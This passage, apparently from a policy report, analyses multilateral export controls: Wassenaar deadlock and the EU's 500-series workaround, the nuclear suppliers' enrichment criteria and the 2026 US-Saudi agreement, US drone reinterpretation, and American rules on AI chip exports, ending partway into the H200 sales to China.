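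Expulsion would leave the existing lists, secretariat and expert meetings in place. But Wassenaar has no procedure for it, and removing a participant would need the agreement of all 42, including Russia. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe avoided this problem by adopting a "consensus minus one" rule in January 1992, which it used that July to suspend Yugoslavia. Wassenaar governments could only adopt such a rule by consensus, so Russia could veto that too.

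Russia has little reason to leave. Membership gives it status and lets it block proposals that could harm its economy or security. Trying to push it out might alienate other participants, and CSIS warns that the group could end up "minus several" members instead of one.

### The American licence exception

The United States can add items to its own list without anyone's agreement, but buyers may then turn to foreign suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (6 September 2024) gives other governments a reason to adopt the same controls.

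The rule requires a licence to export the listed items to any country, as Covington's *US implements plurilateral export controls framework and additional controls* (2024) explains. It makes an exception for countries that have introduced equivalent controls on an item, so American companies can send it to them without applying for a licence. The exception also covers re-exports to and by those countries, according to Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security September 6, 2024* (2024).

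Suppose Japan requires a licence to export a certain type of quantum computer and another country does not. An American manufacturer can ship the computer to an eligible customer in Japan under the exception, but needs a licence to send it to the other country. If that country's laboratories want easier access to American machines, its government can adopt the same control.

The exception applies item by item. CSIS counted 11 countries with similar controls in place or announced (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) and 24 controlled technologies, but not every country qualified for every technology. A government can therefore match the American control on quantum computers without doing the same for chipmaking equipment, and no other government has a veto.

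Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues rule on implementation of export controls on several advanced technologies* (2024) lists chipmaking equipment, metal 3D printing and gate-all-around transistor technology among the items the rule covered. The Wassenaar decision of December 2021 had already controlled software for designing chips with these transistors, and the 2024 rule complemented it by adding the know-how for developing and producing them. AI chips stayed under separate American rules.

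The exception gives governments a reason to adopt the same licence requirement, but not to make the same decision about a buyer. This incentive is weaker where companies don't need much American technology, and those companies may be the suppliers that the United States most wants to bring in.

### How the EU lists what Wassenaar has not adopted

The EU could not simply copy the American approach. It has no seat of its own in Wassenaar, although all its member states except Cyprus participate. The Commission adds items agreed in the regimes to the common EU list by delegated act, but the law limits what such an act can add. In its 2024 white paper, the Commission said the EU could not adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, except in very limited areas such as cyber-surveillance. When Russia vetoed an item in Wassenaar, the item therefore stayed off the EU list as well.

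Member states could still act individually. Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation lets them control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands used it for its 2023 rule on chipmaking equipment. Article 10 lets other member states apply such a control to their own exporters. But goods move freely within the EU, so a company could buy a machine in the Netherlands, take it to a member state without the control and export it from there. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the Commission is concerned about this "forum shopping".

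The Commission's solution relies on the wording of Article 17(1), which allows it to amend the list in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the regimes. A government usually accepts such a commitment by joining a regime's consensus, but the Article does not expressly require consensus. The Commission therefore treats a commitment as sufficient if the member states accept it as Wassenaar participants, even though Wassenaar has not added the item to its list.

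In practice, the procedure has five steps:

1. Wassenaar experts discuss a proposed control, but the participants do not reach consensus.
2. All EU member states accept a commitment to control the item and inform the Commission. They did this on 23 May 2025 and again on 15 April 2026.
3. The Commission drafts a delegated act, consults national experts and adopts it.
4. The Parliament and the Council have their usual period to object.
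5. The Commission publishes the act, which binds exporters in all 27 member states.

The first update took just under six months from the member states' commitments to its entry into force on 15 November 2025. The second, Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, took about seven months and entered into force on 20 November 2026. Wassenaar's own decisions in the same updates took longer, because they dated from the previous December.

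The legal argument is reasonable but open to challenge. If 27 governments can create a regime commitment by notifying the Commission, the words "as members of" hardly limit the Commission's power. Cyprus is not a Wassenaar member, so it cannot have accepted anything as one. The Commission's text may allow for this by saying that the member states accepted the commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". A company that lost a sale could raise these points in court. In the Commission's favour, it had announced the plan in its white paper, and neither the Parliament nor the Council stopped either update.

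The EU's approach still depends on unanimity, but in effect among its 27 member states instead of 42 governments that include Russia. The Commission says that all member states accepted the 2025 commitments, so a single EU government could presumably have blocked them.

The Commission also has this power only for renewable five-year periods. The first ended on 9 September 2026, five days before the Commission adopted that year's update. In July, the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) argued for a tacit five-year extension, under which the power continues unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it.

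### The 500 series

EU list numbers show where an entry comes from. For example, 3A001 is a Wassenaar entry for electronics, 3A101 comes from the missile regime and 3A201 from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Commission created a new block of numbers, the 500 series, for controls that no regime has adopted.

The first entries, in 2025, included quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and very powerful chips. The 2026 update extended the chip control to more data-centre products and added equipment from further along the production process. Some of this equipment supports extreme ultraviolet lithography, such as machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating on a wafer and machines that inspect masks for defects. The update also covers tools that deposit molybdenum or ruthenium one atomic layer at a time, and two types of wafer-cleaning machine.

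Other additions have little to do with AI. They include technology for gas-turbine compressors, printers for explosive devices, and technical databases used in jamming or triggering roadside bombs.

Exporters need permission to send 500-series items to any destination outside the EU, not just China. National Law Review notes that the EU's standing authorisation for its nine trusted partners excludes certain listed items but covers all the EU-only entries. Unlike the American exception, the authorisation applies whether or not the partner has adopted the same control.

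The EU is stricter with Russia. Its sanctions prohibit most exports there of anything on the common dual-use list, so the ban automatically covers each new 500-series item.

### How the lists drift apart

A Wassenaar decision gives governments one text to copy, although they adopt it at different speeds. Without a decision, governments choose their own wording and scope as well as their timing. The table shows when several of them added related controls. The 2024 dates come from CSIS and the 2025 dates from the University of Liège.

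| Government | Date | Technologies covered |
|---|---|---|
| France | February 2024 | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| United Kingdom | March 2024 | Quantum computing, semiconductors, 3D printing |
| Canada | June 2024 | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| Italy | July 2024 | Quantum technologies, semiconductors |
| United States | September 2024 | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, transistor technology, 3D printing |
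| Japan | September 2024 | Quantum computing, semiconductors, scanning electron microscopes |
| New Zealand | October 2025 | Materials processing, electronics, computers |
| European Union | November 2025 | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, powerful chips, 3D printing |

France acted 21 months before the EU as a whole. During that time, an exporter could face a control in France but not in a neighbouring member state.

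The lists can also diverge after governments have adopted similar entries. In 2026 the EU kept its control on quantum computers but removed a general control on the technology for developing, producing or using them. It still controls technology for certain important components. All Wassenaar participants would have been expected to follow if Wassenaar had made that change, but Japan and the United States had no commitment to follow the EU. The United States may eventually have to decide whether a partner's narrower entry is still equivalent enough for the licence exception.

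The United States and the EU number matching items differently. The US numbers end in 900 to 979, while the EU uses the 500 series. A company that sells the same machine from both places therefore has to compare the technical descriptions as well as the codes.

Common EU entries have not replaced national lists. WorldECR reports that more than half of the member states had their own controls in 2025. In April that year, the European Commission (2025) recommended that governments share draft lists with one another before adopting them. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) shows that Spain, the Netherlands and Finland still had entries in the July 2026 compilation. That month the Commission began a public consultation on whether the Dual-Use Regulation was still fit for purpose, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use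 export controls* (2026).

### Whether a new regime would do better

A new regime without Russia could maintain one list and correct it at regular meetings. Members could also exchange denial notifications, which countries are not required to do simply because their lists match. The EU might have a firmer legal basis for its list entries, because member states would have accepted them through a decision of an export-control arrangement.

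Founding a new regime would be difficult, however. Many national laws refer to the Wassenaar lists, so governments could not abolish the arrangement without replacing those references. After they dissolved COCOM in March 1994, they took more than two years to establish its successor. They could avoid such a gap by keeping Wassenaar and adding a fifth regime, as some American researchers and former officials have proposed. But European governments worry that China would see a new group as aimed at it and retaliate against their companies.

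Industry is also divided. CSIS reports that VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 German and European engineering companies, wanted Wassenaar members to implement the proposals they had discussed despite any Russian veto. Two Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to set up its own regime.

Removing Russia would not settle the dispute over China. CSIS's study of U.S. allies found that none, with the partial exception of Taiwan, had country-wide controls like the American ones on advanced chips for China. The allies have the legal means to list more items, so the gap also reflects how willing they are to use them. A new regime would include many of the same governments, which would still have to agree on how much technology to withhold from China.

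Matching national lists is the only one of the three options that has produced controls so far. It is quick, and one unwilling government cannot stop the others. The American licensing system has no common list or regular process for resolving differences, so CSIS's description of it as a de facto multilateral regime is generous.

Wassenaar is also much of the reason the lists match. SIPRI notes that governments used Wassenaar meetings to discuss the controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing that they later adopted separately. American experts have been central to this kind of work. In spring 2009, for example, ten of their proposals succeeded. In March 2025, however, the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced contact with foreign governments. If its experts stay away, partner governments will have fewer shared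 drafts to copy, and the lists are likely to diverge faster.

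## Revising conditions of supply: the nuclear and missile cases

Regimes revise both their control lists and their conditions of supply, which are the terms a buyer has to accept. The nuclear suppliers' conditions for selling uranium enrichment and reprocessing plants grew from a short appeal in 1978 into a detailed set of criteria in 2011. The United States pushed hardest for the criteria, but in July 2026 it signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that may lead it to depart from them.

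Enrichment and reprocessing plants can both make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 19 at 5% enrichment, which is enough for most power reactors, and to four at 20%. Reaching 20% therefore takes most of the separation effort needed to reach 90%, which is weapons grade. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

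### The call for restraint in 1978

Fifteen governments announced the first nuclear guidelines in letters to the IAEA. Paragraph 7 of the guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978), says that suppliers should "exercise restraint" in transferring sensitive plants, technology and weapons-usable material. It does not define restraint or describe a buyer that suppliers should refuse. A supplier that sold a plant was supposed to encourage the buyer to accept foreign participation in running it. The buyer was also supposed to agree not to enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent.

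Existing contracts help explain the mild wording. West Germany had agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing plants, and France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant. Either government could have refused a text that prohibited the sale it had agreed to.

The guidelines were stricter about copied plants. If a buyer built another plant of the same type within an agreed period of at least 20 years, suppliers would presume that the new plant used the technology they had sold, and the buyer would have to accept IAEA safeguards there too.

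The governments' letters show that they understood their adoption of the text differently. Canada said it would also apply other principles it considered relevant. Italy insisted that the guidelines could not limit its rights and obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland admitted that they did not yet have the laws to apply the rules on technology fully. The Soviet Union and three of its allies wanted buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, not just on what they imported. They could demand this of their own customers, but under the guidelines any change to the common text required unanimous consent.

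### What changed after Iraq

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that Iraq had put much of its effort into buying dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover, then using them to build items on the trigger list.

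The suppliers met in Warsaw in the spring of 1992 and adopted separate guidelines for some 65 dual-use items, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992). They also agreed that a country without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all its current and future nuclear activities before it could receive significant new nuclear exports, a policy set out in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992). The Soviet Union and its allies had wanted this condition in 1978.

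The suppliers allowed two kinds of exception. The condition did not apply to contracts from before 3 April 1992 or, for governments that adopted the guidelines later, to contracts from before they adopted them. A supplier could also, in exceptional cases, make a sale that was essential for the safe operation of an existing plant. Russia and China later relied on these exceptions.

The condition for enrichment and reprocessing did not change. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1992) clarifies the trigger list but repeats the 1978 call for restraint, and the later text (IAEA, 2003) still calls only for restraint.

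Full-scope safeguards also left a gap, because a government could fail to declare a site. The IAEA therefore approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, a further agreement that a country can sign to give inspectors more information and wider access. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, explains that inspectors can then visit places without nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and research laboratories, and ask to see undeclared locations. By 2026, 144 countries had brought a protocol into force.

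### From a proposed ban to a set of criteria

In 2003, investigators confirmed that a smuggling ring had supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. President George W. Bush responded in February 2004 by asking members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have a working plant. *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that almost every other government in the group objected. A ban would have made permanent the division between countries that produced nuclear fuel and countries that bought it.

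The United States gave up on the ban in 2008 and accepted criteria that buyers would have to meet. The group then produced a "clean text", a draft with no disputed wording left in brackets. In July 2009 the G8 countries agreed to apply it themselves for a year while the talks continued.

The clean text met further objections. Under it, suppliers were to consider "general conditions of stability and security" around the buyer, and whether the buyer had a credible reason to want its own fuel plants. Turkey, which planned to build nuclear power stations in an unstable region, considered these tests too subjective. It lifted its objection in 2011 after the other governments removed the tests.

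A supplier can still refuse Turkey for the same reasons, because the final text lets suppliers consider any relevant factors "at their national discretion". Hibbs therefore thinks the change had no substance. But the guidelines no longer call for every supplier to ask those questions, so a government that wants to sell has less to explain.

South Africa was the last to agree. It had objected to requiring the Additional Protocol because countries adopt the protocol voluntarily. It consented at the group's June 2011 meeting in the Netherlands, more than seven years after Bush's proposal.

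The new text, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), says that suppliers should not authorise a sale of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the buyer meets all of these criteria:

- It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and fully complies with it.
- It has no serious safeguards breach under consideration by the IAEA's board.
- It follows the group's guidelines and has told the Security Council that it has effective export controls.
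- It has an agreement with the supplier that rules out explosive use, guarantees permanent safeguards and covers resale.
- It has promised the supplier to protect the plant to an agreed standard.
- It accepts international nuclear safety standards.

For enrichment plants, suppliers should also seek a legally binding promise that the plant will never enrich uranium above 20%. The 1978 text had allowed a supplier to consent to higher enrichment. As far as practicable, suppliers should avoid sharing the knowledge needed to design and manufacture the equipment. The buyer of such a "black box" plant gets enriched uranium but cannot build a second plant, much as an API customer gets a model's answers without its weights. Before a transfer begins, the supplier should consult the other governments in the group about the transfer's non-proliferation terms.

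### The allowance for Argentina and Brazil

Negotiators moved the Additional Protocol to a paragraph separate from the six criteria. Under that paragraph, suppliers should authorise transfers only when the buyer has brought into force a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol "or, pending this, is implementing appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA". These agreements include "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials", as approved by the IAEA's board.

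The governments wrote this clause for Argentina and Brazil, which belonged to the group but had not accepted the protocol. Brazil's defence ministry opposed the protocol, and Argentina did not accept it out of consideration for Brazil. Since the early 1990s, the two countries have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency, ABACC.

An earlier draft treated a regional arrangement of this kind as an alternative to the protocol. Some governments and IAEA officials objected, because the IAEA needs the protocol to establish that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities. They also feared that a blanket exemption would make it harder to persuade other countries to sign. The words "pending this" were a compromise, suggesting that the protocol will eventually follow but setting no deadline.

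Brazil took the clause to mean that it could buy enrichment technology without the protocol, and officials from many other supplier countries agreed. Hibbs says the governments knew the wording was vague and accepted it to get the whole package adopted. He saw little immediate risk in this, because he thought it unlikely that any supplier would sell either country the technology in the foreseeable future.

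It is hard to show that the 2011 criteria prevented any sale. Since 1978, suppliers had made very few willing transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology, mostly to countries that already had it. The smugglers had sold technology that Pakistan stole from Dutch and German programmes decades earlier, so conditions on licensed sales would not have stopped them. The criteria were more useful for answering future requests, including those from countries planning their first reactors. A later IAEA edition of the guidelines keeps the opening of the 2011 paragraph on sensitive exports.

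### The exemption for India

While it was seeking stricter rules on enrichment, the United States had already persuaded the group to relax another condition. India, a nuclear-armed country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had not accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, so the 1992 condition barred most new nuclear sales to it. In July 2005, Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to open up civil nuclear trade.

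Congress changed American law in 2006, but the United States also needed all 45 governments in the group to agree to exempt India. France and Russia, which also wanted to sell to India, supported the American request. World Politics Review's *Principles and Proliferation* reports that many people expected routine approval until China hinted that it might block the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that held out for stricter terms. India then restated its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, and the group approved the exemption on 6 September 2008.

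The group left the full-scope safeguards condition as written, so it still applied to other buyers, and decided separately that suppliers could sell trigger-list items to India. When the 2011 criteria made treaty membership a requirement for enrichment and reprocessing technology, Indian newspapers accused the group of breaking its promise. Hibbs rejects the accusation because the exemption expressly left sales of that technology under the guidelines, and India knew in 2008 that the group planned to tighten those guidelines.

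American companies gained less than the Bush administration had hoped. According to the Arms Control Association, none has sold India a reactor since 2008.

### What the United States agreed with Saudi Arabia

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed their nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026, after more than a decade of talks. American law requires such an agreement, called a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel. Since the Bush administration, the United States had required its nuclear partners to have an Additional Protocol. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, notes that Argentina and Brazil are the only current partners without one.

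The agreement describes how the two governments could approve an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, but it does not approve one itself. They would start with a two-year joint study. They could then agree in writing to allow enrichment, initially up to 5%. A further study could lead to a limit of 20%. The agreement does not require the United States to supply enrichment technology, and it rules out sharing some information, such as centrifuge designs.

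According to news reports, the United States might build and operate a black-box plant. The Arms Control Association also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years if the study did not support an American-built plant. Neither plan is in the public text, but they may appear in two side letters, which the administration has classified.

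Instead of the Additional Protocol, the two governments negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out. Inspectors could visit covered sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if already there. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, described this as "added layers of very stringent verification". But the agreement covers only sites where the two countries cooperate, so it would apparently exclude uranium mining and milling that Saudi Arabia carried out alone. It also does not seem to let inspectors demand access to undeclared sites, which is the main purpose of the protocol.

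### Whether the agreement breaches the guidelines

| 2011 guidelines | Saudi Arabia and the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|
| Enrichment limit of 20% | 5% at first, possibly 20% after a further study |
| Buyer does not get the knowledge to copy the plant | Centrifuge designs excluded, other arrangements not yet settled |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Saudi Arabia negotiated one in 2024 |
| Additional Protocol, or appropriate safeguards "pending this" | No protocol, bilateral safeguards at covered sites |
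| Effective export controls | The US assessment says Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive controls |
| Supplier consults the group before a transfer begins | No transfer yet |

The 20% limit is the same as the one in the guidelines, although it has attracted much of the criticism. The dispute over compliance is mainly about the protocol. The Arms Control Association reads the guidelines as requiring it for enrichment technology, except where a regional arrangement exists, and says the Trump administration has rejected this condition without a clear explanation. The administration's public assessment of the proliferation risks does not discuss the difference from the guidelines. *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026), a later Arms Control Association article, argues that the United States risks weakening a rule it spent years persuading others to accept. Critics also point out that the Saudi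 crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, has said his country would quickly seek a bomb if Iran got one.

Officials have defended the agreement on other grounds. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright says it upholds "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation", but the statement does not mention the suppliers' guidelines. The administration also says the agreement complies with the Atomic Energy Act, according to Geo News' *US, Saudi Arabia reach landmark civil nuclear power deal* (2026), but the Act does not require the protocol.

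Supporters say that critics are holding Saudi Arabia to an unusually strict standard. The "gold standard" requires a buyer to accept the protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing, and Menton confirms that only two of the 26 American agreements in force, with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan, meet it. This is a fair reply to people who want Saudi Arabia to renounce enrichment altogether, but it doesn't answer those who want it to accept the protocol, as nearly all American partners have.

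The wording of the guidelines offers a better defence. Their conditions apply when a supplier authorises a transfer, and the United States has not authorised one. The bilateral arrangement might also count as "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", especially as the IAEA's board has to approve it before cooperation starts. But the clause's words "pending this" imply that the buyer is moving towards adopting the protocol, and Saudi Arabia has refused to. The clause was also meant to cover regional arrangements like ABACC, and an agreement between a supplier and its customer is not one.

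Signing the agreement therefore did not breach the guidelines, but approving an enrichment plant on its present terms probably would. Saudi Arabia's weak export controls would be a second obstacle.

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that Saudi Arabia could otherwise have turned to China or Russia. "We're not the only show in town", he said, as quoted in KJLH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*. The competition is real for reactors, since Saudi Arabia has invited bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. The argument is less convincing for enrichment. Menton notes that neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in transferring enrichment technology to customers. Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell a reactor with fuel for its whole working life, which gives it a reason not to help the buyer make its own.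 The Carnegie Endowment (2018) pointed out that every country that had developed enrichment technology for power-reactor fuel belonged to the suppliers' group, so the guidelines also cover Saudi Arabia's likely alternatives.

When a supplier loosens its terms for one buyer, others may ask for the same. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, but it can seek changes if the United States gives another country in the region more favourable terms.

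### The review in Congress

The administration sent the agreement to Congress in August 2026. It takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. If the president vetoes the resolution, Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him. Four House Democrats introduced such a resolution in September. Congress has never passed one against a nuclear cooperation agreement, according to Reuters' *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*.

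On 3 December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) still forecast that the agreement would enter into force later that month. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November's elections, so the new Congress could make the agreement harder to carry out, for example by trying to make exports conditional on the Additional Protocol, though Trump could veto that too. Trump has also made it a condition that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although the agreement does not mention the accords.

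### Large drones under the missile guidelines

The United States has reinterpreted one supplier guideline to allow more exports. The Missile Technology Control Regime applies a strong presumption of denial to large drones as well as missiles, and its guidelines allow such sales only on rare occasions. The American MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven armed drone, exceeds the regime's range and payload limits several times over.

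American officials thought these limits were out of date. The regime's founders were worried about cruise missiles in 1987, but a Reaper drone returns to base like a piloted aircraft, and the regime does not cover piloted aircraft. China, which is outside the regime, was also selling armed drones to countries the United States had turned down, including Saudi Arabia.

The United States asked its partners to relax the treatment of slower drones but could not get consensus. In July 2020, the first Trump administration said it would act alone. It would treat selected large drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as if they belonged to the regime's less sensitive category, which has no general presumption of denial. In September 2025, the second Trump administration went further and said it would review exports of large military drones much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft.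 News reports linked the change to a possible sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

Officials could point out that the guidelines let the exporting government decide each sale and do not forbid drone sales. That argument would justify an occasional exception more easily than a policy for a whole class of aircraft. The guidelines also do not distinguish by speed. If a partner that wanted to export a large cruise missile invented a distinction that suited it, the United States would find it harder to object. SIPRI says the United States was a leading member of all four regimes "until recently".

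### How a guideline changes

These cases show four ways a guideline can change. In two, the whole group agrees, and in the other two a single supplier acts alone.

| Kind of change | Who agrees | How to recognise it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment | Every member | The group publishes a new text that applies to all buyers | Enrichment criteria, 2011 |
| Exemption | Every member | A separate decision names a buyer and leaves the general rule alone | India, 2008 |
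| Reinterpretation | The supplier alone | A government announces a new reading of the same text | Large drones, 2020 and 2025 |
| Disregard | The supplier alone | A sale goes ahead that the text appears to rule out, and most other members reject any excuse | Russian fuel for India, Chinese reactors for Pakistan |

Governments rarely admit to disregarding a guideline. Russia sent reactor fuel to India in 2001, before India's exemption, and said the fuel was essential for safety. Most other group members rejected this argument. China announced two more reactors for Pakistan in 2010 and said they were covered by an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes sales by both countries as tests of the group's credibility, because neither buyer had the full-scope safeguards that the guidelines required.

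A government that disregards a guideline can therefore look much like one that is reinterpreting it. To distinguish the two, it helps to check whether the government explained its reading before it had a sale to defend, whether it would accept the same reading from a rival, and how the other members responded. Although the 2020 drone policy stretched the guidelines' wording, it counts as reinterpretation because it was public and included a speed limit that others could check.

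The consensus rule makes it much harder to tighten a guideline than to apply it more loosely. The United States needed every other member's agreement to add the enrichment criteria, which took seven years of negotiations, but it could change its drone policy alone. A member that opposes a looser reading can protest or relax its own policy in response, but it cannot veto another government's licence.

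If the United States decides to supply enrichment technology to Saudi Arabia, it could ask the group for an exemption, as it did for India. It could instead reinterpret the "pending this" clause by arguing that the bilateral safeguards satisfy it, or go ahead without a justification that the other members accept. The two-year joint study is due to begin when the agreement takes effect. If the agreement takes effect in December 2026, the decision will come no earlier than the end of 2028, shortly before the next American president takes office.

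## How United States rules shape other suppliers' controls on AI chips

The United States has more power over other suppliers of AI chips than over its partners in missile export controls, whose drone policies it could not change when it revised its own without their consent. Almost every advanced chip depends on American technology at some stage, and American law can apply to a chip even if a foreign company makes it abroad and sells it to a foreign buyer. The United States can therefore set terms for much of the trade without agreeing on a guideline with anyone. Other governments have found those terms hard to match because the United States has changed them repeatedly since January 2025.

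### The foreign direct product rule

In 2018 American officials could not block ASML's sale to China themselves, because American parts made up less than 25% of the machine's value. The foreign direct product rule has no such threshold, because it depends on the technology used to make a product, whatever the product contains.

*Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a regulation published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes two ways foreign goods can come under American jurisdiction. The goods may be the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or they may come from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. A single essential etching machine based on controlled American technology can therefore bring a foreign factory's chips under the rule.

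Many sales under United States jurisdiction need no licence, but the seller still has to check the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959. *Out of Control*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, says that until 2019 the rule covered military items and satellites without much controversy. In 2020 the first Trump administration used it to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei with American technology. The Biden administration applied it to advanced chips for China in October 2022. *United States Announces Export Controls* explains that this move cut off China's indirect access to American technology through foreign manufacturers.

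The version for AI chips originally covered only certain destinations, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). In January 2025 the Biden administration extended it to "any location worldwide" (text reproduced by AGORA). The Trump administration has since removed most of that month's framework, but Morrison Foerster notes that it kept the worldwide scope.

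*Out of Control* criticizes the expansion, partly because affected companies are unlikely to challenge it in court or to win if they do. Most foreign chipmakers comply because they need American tools, software and customers, and the United States can cut them off if they break its rules.

Other leading exporters can copy the method. In October 2025, China announced licence requirements for some foreign goods made with its rare earths or rare-earth technology, even where the rare earths made up only 0.1% of the goods' value. It suspended the measure a month later as part of a trade truce with the United States.

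### A chip that passes through three countries

Suppose an Israeli company designs a data-centre chip with a TPP of 6,000, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a Malaysian company wants to buy it. No American company is involved, but American rules apply as follows:

1. The chip is on the American control list, because its TPP is above 4,800.
2. TSMC's factory uses essential machines based on American technology, so the chip meets the product test of the foreign direct product rule.
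3. The rule covers every destination, so the chip is under American jurisdiction wherever it goes.
4. Malaysia is one of five countries that the United States added to its licensing requirements in November 2026. The sale needs an American licence unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States.
5. TSMC may also need a licence to release the chip at all. Holland & Knight explain that designers from Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under the November rule, so TSMC needs a licence unless the United States has already approved the designer individually.

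If the buyer were Dutch, the fourth step would normally not apply, but the fifth would. If the buyer were Chinese, American officials would refuse by default. Taiwan's export controls would also apply, but its government could not waive the American requirements.

### The three tiers of January 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was the most systematic attempt to turn this power into a worldwide policy. It divided countries into three tiers. The top tier was 18 allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, which could buy chips without a national limit. The middle tier included most of the world's countries. The bottom tier was China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, and officials would by default deny licenses to export chips to them.

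A middle-tier country could receive roughly 50,000 advanced chips. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that officials would presume approval until the country used up this allocation, then refuse further applications. Small orders, totalling up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s (26,900,000 ÷ 15,832), did not count towards the allocation.

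Companies could get more chips by accepting security conditions. A trusted company from a middle-tier country could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips over two years. Trusted companies from the United States and its close allies could build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. They had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of their controlled chips in the United States.

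According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its country's allocation to 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. This arrangement was closer to a supplier guideline than anything that followed, because a government could see in advance what the United States wanted and would give in return.

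The United States chose the tiers alone, putting ten EU member states in the top tier and 17 in the middle, although goods move freely between them. The European Commission objected at once that every member state should be able to buy American chips without limits. The United States also ranked partners such as Poland, Israel and Singapore below others.

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and from American partners. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* says that BIS announced no replacement but left the earlier licence requirements in place for China, most of the Middle East and Chinese-owned companies everywhere.

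BIS also warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, risked violating American rules. The warning again relies on the foreign direct product rule, because a Chinese chip may have been made using American technology without permission. A data-centre company in a third country could therefore face American penalties for buying a Chinese substitute.

### Sales of the H200 to China

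The next change came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell Chinese customers the H200, then its second-best AI chip, if the US government received 25% of an unspecified sum. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, the chips would travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, and the government would collect its 25% as an import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the route through the United States.

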